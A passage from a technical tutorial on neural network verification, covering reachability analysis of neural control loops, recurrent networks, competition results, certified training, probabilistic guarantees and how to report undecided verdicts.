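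The property to verify is usually that the state never enters an unsafe set within a given time, or that it reaches a goal set. To check it, a verifier can compute an over-approximation of the states after one step, use that as the input set for the next step, and so on, as the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes. The whole computation is sound because each step is sound. But if the set computed at one step includes unreachable states, the next step starts from those states too.

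We can see this by feeding the output of the two-neuron example back into its input. Suppose x₁ is the state, x₂ is a disturbance that takes a new value between −1 and 1 at every step, and the next x₁ is y/2. The output never exceeds 2, so the state stays between 0 and 1 after the first step. Star sets prove only y ≤ 3 at the first step, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the state. This bound grows to 1.79 after the second step, 2.05 after the third and 3.54 after the tenth. Boxes give bounds of 2, 3, 4 and 11 after the same steps. If the property is that the state stays below 2, star sets prove it for two steps and then return "unknown".

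Tightening the bounds at one step therefore also tightens them at all later steps. The joint constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 from the earlier section certifies y ≤ 2 at the first step. The second step then starts from the true range, and the bound on the state stays at 1 however long the loop runs.

### The wrapping effect

The excess can grow even without a network or anything to relax. For example, the states might start in a square with side 1, and the plant might rotate every state by 45 degrees around the square's centre at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has side √2. The next step rotates this whole box, including the corners that contain no real states, so the new box has side 2. After ten steps the side is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 and the area is 1,024 times too large. The true set never changes size, and after every second step it is exactly the original square.

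This is called the wrapping effect, because the loss comes from wrapping each new set in a simple shape. Zonotopes and star sets avoid it here because they can rotate with the square. With a real network and a nonlinear plant, they gain new terms at every step, and merging terms to keep the tool fast brings back some of the wrapping.

*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how suddenly a computed set can grow. The system has two state variables, both starting between 0.7 and 0.9. The tool Polar approximates the network by a polynomial plus an error interval, which widened from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. The corresponding interval for the plant grew only from ±0.17 to ±0.46, so most of the excess came from the network. The states in 1,000 simulated runs stayed close together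 throughout.

When verification of a closed loop returns unknown, the computed sets often fit tightly around the simulated runs at first, then widen until they touch the unsafe region late in the run or extend outside the goal region. In bad cases they grow until the tool can no longer enclose the plant's motion and aborts. Plotting the sets together with simulations shows at which step they start to widen, which is usually well before the step where the proof fails.

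### Keeping state and control connected

A controller is meant to counteract deviations, and a stable system can look unstable if the verifier doesn't track how the controller's output depends on the state. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller computes u = −x/2, so the state halves at every step. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding these intervals as if x and u were independent gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

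The remedy is to describe the control input as a function of the state. Many tools do this with Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial in the initial state plus an error interval. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between using CROWN to bound the controller and using Taylor models to follow the plant until the next control step, and keeps both in one shared representation.

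The error interval does not track dependence, so wrapping still affects it. "Shrink wrapping" absorbs the interval into the polynomial part. According to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), this may temporarily enlarge the set but reduces the error in the long run. The usual version works badly with many state variables, so the paper applies it separately to the physical state and the controller's internal state.

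### Smaller sets and shorter time steps

Splitting the initial set helps more when the network runs in a loop than when it runs once, because each part starts with less excess to feed back. The number of parts still multiplies with every state variable the tool splits.

For a plant that moves continuously, the tool sets the length of the time steps that divide the motion between two control actions. Shorter time steps make each enclosure more accurate, but the tool must then chain more enclosures together. The tool can't change the control period, because it is part of the system. A controller that acts every 0.02 seconds runs 500 times in ten seconds, and each run can add excess.

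### Computing several steps at once

In the rotation example, two steps together rotate the square by 90 degrees, which maps it onto itself. A verifier that treats each pair of steps as one operation can cover all ten steps in five operations without enlarging the box.

For a real control loop, the verifier puts several copies of the network and the plant into one optimisation problem. Researchers call this a symbolic computation, and they call computing a single step from the previous set a concrete one. If the problem covers the entire run, the method is called one-shot reachability, a term that *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) also uses. The time needed to solve the problem can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

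Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, automate the choice of how many steps to combine, which they call temporal refinement. The user sets a time budget, and the algorithm has two phases:

1. It computes the set after one step, then after two steps jointly, then three, always starting from the initial set. After each computation it estimates whether it can afford a longer one and still finish the run.
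2. When it can't, it continues from the last set in jumps of about the same length until it reaches the end.

The early sets are tight, so little excess is present when the jumps begin. Sidrane and Tumova compared this approach with one-step computation and with a hand-tuned schedule. The table shows their results for a model car with two controllers. "Volume" and "width" give the size of the computed sets relative to boxes around a million simulated states.

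| Controller | Method | Time | Volume | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | One step at a time | 10.3 s | 37.7 | 1.88 |
| 100 neurons | Tuned by hand | 400 s | 4.90 | 1.31 |
| 100 neurons | TTT | 117 s | 3.89 | 1.28 |
| 200 neurons | One step at a time | 11.1 s | 37.9 | 1.85 |
| 200 neurons | Tuned by hand | 378 s | 5.29 | 1.30 |
| 200 neurons | TTT | 131 s | 4.43 | 1.29 |

TTT took 65% to 71% less time than the hand-tuned schedule on the car, and 21% to 24% less on a pendulum and on a cart with a rotating weight, with similar or smaller errors. Comparing volumes exaggerates the error of one-step computation because small errors in width multiply across dimensions. Sidrane and Tumova measured only the size of the sets, so we don't know how many unknown verdicts TTT would resolve. TTT is a heuristic, and a larger budget doesn't guarantee tighter sets.

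Another way to shorten the chain is to work from both ends. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes forward from the initial set for most of the run, and backward from the unsafe set for the rest. The backward sets contain every state that might enter the unsafe region in the remaining steps. If the last forward set overlaps none of the backward sets, and no forward set touches the unsafe region, the system is safe. In the rotation example, five steps in each direction enlarge each box's side by a factor of 5.7, compared with 32 for one box carried through all ten steps.

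Backward steps take more computation, partly because the verifier has to start with the whole operating range as the possible set of earlier states. It then narrows this range by feeding each result back in as the new range. Akinwande and colleagues therefore use forward steps at least three quarters of the time, for example in 15 out of 20 steps. They report that the combination improves on forward analysis alone.

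### What tools can settle now

The ARCH workshop runs a yearly friendly competition for neural network control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, in which four tools attempted twelve benchmarks containing 23 separate questions. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach together proved 14 properties and refuted seven, and CROWN-Reach settled all 21 by itself.

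Eight of the 23 questions concern an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They are easier than the original problem, which lets the pilot choose among several accelerations, because the pilot in them always picks the middle one or always picks the worst one. Three of the 14 proofs depend on this simplification.

Refuting a property also takes more care than for a single network, because simulating a continuous plant introduces errors. CORA first runs random simulations. If one violates the property, CORA encloses that run with reachability analysis to confirm that the violation is real.

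The table shows the questions where the three tools differed most, and how many parts each tool split the initial set into when the report gives that number.

| Question | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | proved, 9 s | proved, 3 s, 12 parts | proved, 66 s, 240 parts |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | proved, 67 s, 225 parts | proved, 825 s, 72 parts |
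| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s, 1,024 parts | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s, 640 parts | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s, 25 parts | proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | smaller initial set only | unknown | no result |

No tool was best throughout, so an unknown verdict from one is a good reason to try another. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for an initial set 100 times narrower in each of six variables, while CORA proved it for the full set in half a minute.

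The last two questions remain open. For the pole, CORA succeeded after the initial range of each of the four variables was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the tools' sets grow too large because the control steps are so frequent, at one every 0.02 seconds.

In the docking problem, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit. The thin starting margin probably matters too, since at the worst allowed starting point the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, a gap of less than 2%. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities, which makes that margin about 30 times wider.

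The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This changes the system and can change the correct verdict. It found a real violation for a single pendulum that the other three tools had proved safe under sample-and-hold. For a problem about controlling an aircraft's orientation, its results table lists a violation, but the accompanying text reports a proof.

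Verdicts improved little between 2025 and 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same twelve benchmarks, and the four returning tools reached essentially the same answers. The main change in 2026 was speed. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026. It settled 15 questions and left the rest unknown because its sets were too large.

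The networks in these benchmarks have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, which makes them far smaller than many networks that verifiers handle in isolation. Much of the difficulty comes from the repeated interaction with the plant.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network contains a loop. It processes a sequence, such as the sounds in a recording, and at each step computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the new input. Excess in the hidden state therefore carries over from step to step, as it does in a controlled system.

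The obvious approach is to unroll the network into a long feedforward network with a copy for each step, but this soon becomes too large to verify. Another is to look for an invariant, a set that the hidden state provably never leaves. This scales better, but Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) note in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* that accumulated error can make the result unknown. They instead carry star sets from step to step, either exactly or with triangle relaxations.

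The exact version may have to split a set at every unstable neuron in every step. On a small speaker-recognition network, one input needed 3 star sets after five steps, 34 after ten, 377 after fifteen and 4,181 after twenty, and the time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. But for ten of the 25 inputs tested, a single star set was still enough after twenty steps.

The relaxed version needs only one star set, but it can lose precision as the sequence gets longer. On one larger network, it proved robustness for 23 of 25 inputs after five steps, 21 after ten, 10 after fifteen and 9 after twenty. On another, it proved 24 or 25 at all four lengths, so precision doesn't always fall as sequences get longer.

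Some of the lost proofs may also be of false properties. The exact analysis of the small network found 4 inputs that were not robust after five steps and 12 after twenty. An earlier invariant-based tool, RnnVerify, had reported proofs that all 25 were robust at every length up to twenty. It still did so when Tran, Choi and colleagues raised the allowed input change from 0.01 to 1, so its proofs can't be trusted here.

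Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, handle both kinds of loop together, with one recurrent network as the controller and another as a model of the plant. They pair each later state with the initial state that led to it, which preserves the dependence between the two throughout the run. The user sets how many ReLUs the tool may treat exactly. The tool ranks the unstable ReLUs from all layers and time steps by the area of their triangle relaxations, treats those with the largest areas exactly and relaxes the rest.

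Raising the limit never makes the computed set larger, and a high enough limit makes it exact. But the area doesn't reflect how strongly a neuron affects later states, so the ranking may use up the limit on neurons that matter little. Zhang and Xu illustrate the trade-off over five steps with a network of ten hidden neurons, which is too small to show how well the method scales.

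## When refinement is not enough

Some properties stay undecided no matter how we refine the abstraction. One benchmark in the 2026 competition had 60 questions about image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen had trained to be robust. The entrants together settled 39, and 21 remain open. When refinement fails, we can change the tool, the claim, the network or the kind of guarantee, and each change affects what we can conclude afterwards.

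### Trying another verifier

A second verifier is worth trying because tools fail on different questions. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers at their default settings, as a non-expert would, on 79 image classifiers with 100 images each. Each tool ran only on the kinds of network it supports.

The results for tanh networks show how much the choice of tool can matter. On handwritten digits, VeriNet, which ran on ordinary processors, settled 556 of 600 questions, while α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, the two tools for graphics processors that support tanh, settled 319 between them. On small colour images, VeriNet settled none of 600 questions and the other two settled 497. All but three of those 497 verdicts were violations, so the second result may reflect the tools' attacks more than their bounds. These are older versions of the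 tools, so the ranking is probably out of date.

How much a second tool adds depends on which tool was tried first. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 questions above. All the other tools together added only one verdict, a violation that vibecheck found in 4.2 seconds. PyRAT settled 16, so switching from it to α,β-CROWN would have added 22 verdicts. A weaker tool can still be faster on some questions. NeuralSAT settled 20, but it proved one property in 14 seconds that took α,β-CROWN 69 seconds and vibecheck 246.

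A single sound proof or valid counterexample settles whether a property holds, no matter how many other tools have failed to decide it. Five unknown verdicts are no better evidence for the property than one.

Verdicts from different tools can also conflict. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 questions, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and vibecheck refuted 17. These add up to 51, so the tools must have disagreed on at least one question, yet the organisers penalised neither. The likely explanation is a borderline counterexample, which is valid under the rules but does not overturn a proof. Anyone who pools verdicts should check for such conflicts and report them as borderline, instead of keeping whichever answer came first.

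### Stopping runs that will not finish

Branch and bound can spend most of its time on verification queries it does not settle. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, ran α,β-CROWN on 7,519 queries with a limit of 600 seconds each. It settled 5,785. The other 1,734 timed out and took up about 289 of the experiment's 326 hours.

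Their method tries to recognise such runs early:

1. Run the verifier on a training set of similar questions, up to the full time limit. Every ten seconds, record how the run is going, and at the end record whether it finished.
2. For each of these checkpoints, train a classifier to predict from the recorded numbers whether a run will time out. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.
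3. On a new question, pause every ten seconds and consult the classifier for that checkpoint. If it predicts a timeout with more than 99% confidence, stop and return "unknown".

Some of the recorded numbers stay fixed during a run, such as the number of unstable neurons, the first certified bounds and how close an attack came to a violation. Others change, including the number of cases so far, the share of them already closed, the current bounds and the depth of the search tree. Someone without a trained classifier can watch the same numbers. If the worst bound has hardly moved for several minutes while the list of open cases keeps growing, the run is unlikely to finish.

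With early stopping, the time for α,β-CROWN fell from 326 hours to 71, and it lost 17 of its 5,785 verdicts. Across all three verifiers they tested, the method lost 41 of 13,348 verdicts, or 0.3%. The average over all combinations of verifier and benchmark was a 64% reduction in running time, but the combinations differ a lot:

| Verifier and benchmark | Hours without early stopping | Hours with it | Verdicts lost |
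|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, vision transformers | 41.9 | 1.9 | 0 of 251 |
| α,β-CROWN, "Marabou" image classifiers | 51.7 | 2.5 | 1 of 193 |
| VeriNet, "Marabou" image classifiers | 54.3 | 6.4 | 8 of 176 |
| α,β-CROWN, small convolutional network | 1.3 | 1.0 | 10 of 979 |

The last row shows a poor tradeoff because the classifier had almost no timeouts to learn from and little time to save. α,β-CROWN had already settled all but one of that benchmark's 980 questions.

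These figures come from a simulation on recorded runs, and they leave out the time for collecting the training data. In each round of the test, Kaulen and colleagues trained on four fifths of the questions and stopped runs early only on the rest. The method is therefore worth using when many more questions of the same kind will follow, for example when a team checks every new version of a network. For a single batch of a few hundred questions, collecting the training data could take up most of the time saved.

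Stopping a run early doesn't affect soundness, because a wrong prediction by the classifier can lose a verdict but can't produce a false proof. It does affect what we can conclude from the number of unknown verdicts. If the classifier stopped a run after 20 seconds, we shouldn't record it as a timeout at 600 seconds.

### Proving a smaller claim

A run that stops early still leaves valid bounds behind. Suppose we want to prove y ≤ 2.1 for the two-neuron example by splitting inputs, and time runs out after we have cut the square at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5. From left to right, the three parts have certified bounds of 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. We haven't proved the claim, but we have proved two others:

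- y ≤ 2.4 for the whole input set, because 2.4 is the worst of the three bounds.
- y ≤ 2.1 wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5, which is 75% of the square.

The second result can be useful in practice. A system that uses the network can check whether x₁ ≤ 0.5 before it relies on the output, and fall back on something simpler when it isn't. (Here we didn't even need to split. The very first linear bound, y ≤ x₁ + 2, already proves y ≤ 2.5 on the same 75%.)

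"75% proved" does not mean "75% likely to be true". The same three bounds also prove the false claim y ≤ 1.9 on the same 75% of the square. All the violations are in the remaining quarter, where the bound is loosest. This is typical, because the parts a verifier proves first are the ones where the output is far from the limit.

Percentages of volume also become meaningless with many inputs. For a colour image with 3,072 inputs, shrinking every pixel's range by just 1% leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the original volume. A proof for the smaller box would be nearly as good as one for the original, but its coverage would round to zero. For images, it's better to report the size of the pixel change that the verifier could certify.

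To find that size, we can shrink the whole input set evenly. With both inputs of the example between −r and r, the star-set bound is 3r, and a search by halving closes in on the limit for y ≤ 2.5:

| r | Star-set bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | proved |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | proved |
| 0.875 | 2.625 | unknown |
| 0.8125 | 2.4375 | proved |

More steps would bring r close to 0.83, although the claim is true up to 1.25. A certified radius is only a lower limit on how far the property holds. If network A has a larger certified radius than network B, A may be more robust, or it may only be easier to verify.

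The smaller set also has to be large enough for the purpose. If x₁ and x₂ are sensor errors that can reach ±1, a proof for ±0.83 leaves out errors that will occur. Similarly, CORA succeeded on the pole-balancing controller in the last section only after the initial set had shrunk to under 3% of its original volume. The proof is valid, but it only covers a pole that starts much closer to upright than the benchmark requires.

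### Training a network that is easier to verify

If we are free to change the network, we can train one that coarse bounds are enough to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Certified training uses an abstraction to compute an upper bound on the loss over a box of inputs around each example, and adjusts the weights to lower that bound.

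The two-neuron example shows why this can reduce accuracy. Boxes give y ≤ 4, and we want them to prove y ≤ 2.5. Multiplying both output weights by 0.625 lowers the box bound to 2.5, so the proof succeeds, but it also lowers the true maximum from 2 to 1.25. If 2 was the correct output at the input (1, 0), the network is now wrong by 0.75 there. The original network already satisfied y ≤ 2.5, so the change was needed only because the box bound was loose.

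With star sets, multiplying by 0.83 would have been enough. But tighter abstractions don't necessarily work better for training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that methods based on interval bound propagation, which uses boxes, currently give the best results even though their bounds are relatively loose.

The original version of this training, from 2019, mixes the ordinary loss with the certified one:

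κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0 while the boxes grow to their full size. Training was unstable without this gradual start, which took hundreds of passes through the training data.

Newer methods mix in an adversarial loss, which is the loss at the worst input that a PGD attack finds. The attack usually underestimates the true worst case and boxes overestimate it, so a value in between may be closer to the truth. MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average:

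α · (certified loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss).

SABR first runs the attack, then picks a smaller box near the input the attack found and passes that box through the network. To compare SABR with MTL-IBP, we treat y as the loss. In the example, PGD finds 2 and boxes give 4, so MTL-IBP with α = ½ uses 3. If SABR uses a box half as wide in each direction, with x₁ from 0 to 1 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5, both hidden neurons reach at most 1.5, and the result is again 3.

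Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP gives a sound bound in general, because SABR leaves out most of the input set and MTL-IBP averages in the loss from an attack. That's acceptable during training because the proof comes afterwards, when a sound verifier checks the finished network on the full input set.

CORA's developers use set-based training, which replaces the boxes with zonotopes and processes many of them at once on a graphics processor. They also contributed a competition benchmark with networks trained ordinarily, with interval bound propagation, or with set-based training. In Ladner and colleagues' results for this benchmark, SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, found 21 of the 25 proofs that the best tools found, compared with about a third over all the benchmarks it ran on. Certified training may well be the reason, but the totals mix all three kinds of network, so they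 don't prove it. A network can also be easy to verify without being robust. In this benchmark, 127 of the 180 properties turned out to be false.

The loss of accuracy on real networks is large. Networks trained in the ordinary way correctly classify well over 90% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. The networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for the competition correctly classified about 84% when trained for robustness to pixel changes of 2/255, and only 57% when trained for 8/255. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66% and 35% of the images, respectively.

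The training settings control this trade-off, so when each method is reported with a single pair of numbers, one can appear to beat another only because its developers chose a different balance between accuracy and robustness. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched automatically for good settings for each method and compared the whole range of trade-offs. They often found better settings than the original papers had reported, and concluded that recent progress was smaller than it had seemed, especially for larger pixel changes. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy had to stay high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. It therefore helps to decide how much ordinary accuracy can be given up before choosing a method for retraining a network.

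A proof about the retrained network is a full proof, but it applies only to that network. Whether the old network has the property remains unknown, so retraining doesn't help an auditor who has to assess a network already in use.

### Accepting a probabilistic guarantee

NNV and n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University, can also use conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a guarantee about the next random draw from a random sample. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV's version can scale better than star sets to large networks and inputs, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

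Random sampling can give a probabilistic bound on a network's output without any abstraction. If we draw 999 random inputs from the input set and then one more in the same way, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to produce the largest output. The chance that the last input's output exceeds all the others is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, so the largest of the first 999 outputs is an upper bound on it with a probability of at least 99.9%.

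This probability is an average over all the samples we might have drawn, and ours may have been lucky. We need more inputs to make a stronger statement. If about 3,000 random inputs produce no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that violations make up less than 0.1% of the inputs. The number of samples doesn't depend on the network's depth or how many unstable neurons it has, which is why such methods scale so well.

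We lose the guarantee for every input. In the two-neuron example, PGD refuted the claim y ≤ 1.999 in four steps, but only about one input in 4,000 violates it. A sample of 999 inputs contains no violation about 78% of the time. In those cases we would correctly report that a random input satisfies the claim with a probability of at least 99.9%, even though the claim is false.

A probabilistic guarantee is reasonable when the inputs are random, as with sensor noise, and we know their distribution well enough to sample from it. It's nearly worthless against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. The planted violations in SoundnessBench occupy such tiny regions that random sampling would almost certainly miss them.

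The number of uses matters too. At a violation rate of 0.1%, a network that runs a million times could produce a thousand violations. If the inputs in operation come from a different distribution than the sample, the estimate from the sample no longer applies.

A report should therefore give the probability, the distribution and the number of samples for such a result, and never list it as "proved". Such a result is still more informative than the "unsat" verdicts from SobolBox, which are also not proofs and have no stated probability.

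### Reporting unknown verdicts

How we count undecided properties can change which of two networks looks better. One example is Kaulen's test of α,β-CROWN on his six networks, with 10,000 images for each. Of the 60,000 questions, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 830 hours of running time without a verdict. The last column of the table gives a range, from the share of images proved robust to the share that would be robust if every property that timed out were true.

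| Images and pixel change | Network | Correct label | Proved robust | Timeout | Possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
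| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

In the first two rows, the standard network scores higher than the wide network if we count timeouts as unsafe, 66.0% to 60.3%. If we count them as safe, the wide network scores higher, 74.6% to 72.6%. If we leave them out and divide by the settled questions only, the two are almost level, at 70.7% for the standard network and 70.4% for the wide one.

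For both networks, about 11% of the images get the right label but have a known violation. The networks therefore differ mainly in how many questions α,β-CROWN could settle, and we can't tell from these data which one is more robust. If the same share of timed-out images is robust for both, the wide network is more robust when that share exceeds 74%. The ranges for the other two pairs also overlap, so we can't rank the networks in any of the three pairs from the verdicts.

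A property can be false even when attacks have failed and the verifier has timed out. The competition's benchmark included 18 questions, three for each network, on which α,β-CROWN had timed out at 1,000 seconds. If the results list each network's questions from easiest to hardest, as they seem to, the entrants settled three of the 18, and all three properties were false. Violations are often quicker to find than proofs, so this doesn't mean that most timed-out properties are false.

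Certified accuracy, the usual measure in research papers, is the share of images proved robust. It is a lower limit on the share that are robust, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the share that are vulnerable.

A few rules follow from these examples:

- **Give separate counts for proved, violated, unknown and timeout**, as shares of all the questions. If a classifier stopped some runs early, count those separately too.
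- **Never add unknown verdicts or timeouts to the safe or the unsafe side.** If a single figure is necessary, give the range, as in the last column above.
- **State the time limit, hardware, tool version and settings.** A timeout at 100 seconds on a laptop means much less than one at 1,000 seconds on a large graphics processor.
- **Explain how the questions were chosen.** The competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out everything that plain CROWN can prove, so its share of unknown verdicts is higher than it would be for randomly chosen images.
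- **Print the original claim next to any smaller one**, with the exact input set for which the proof holds.
- **Keep the input for every violation**, so that others can run it through the network themselves.

These rules matter most where somebody has to approve the system. Collins Aerospace, which contributed a benchmark on predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts, says that new aviation products based on machine learning need approval from certification authorities. In its benchmark, seven tools settled all 62 questions, with 45 proofs and 17 violations. If one had stayed unknown, the developers would have had no proof to offer for that property and would have needed other evidence, a restricted operating range or a different network.

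For the two-neuron example, a good report after a star-set run could be short: "The verdict on y ≤ 2.5 for inputs between −1 and 1 is unknown. The certified upper bound on y is 3, and the largest output found is 2. The claim is proved for inputs between −0.83 and 0.83."
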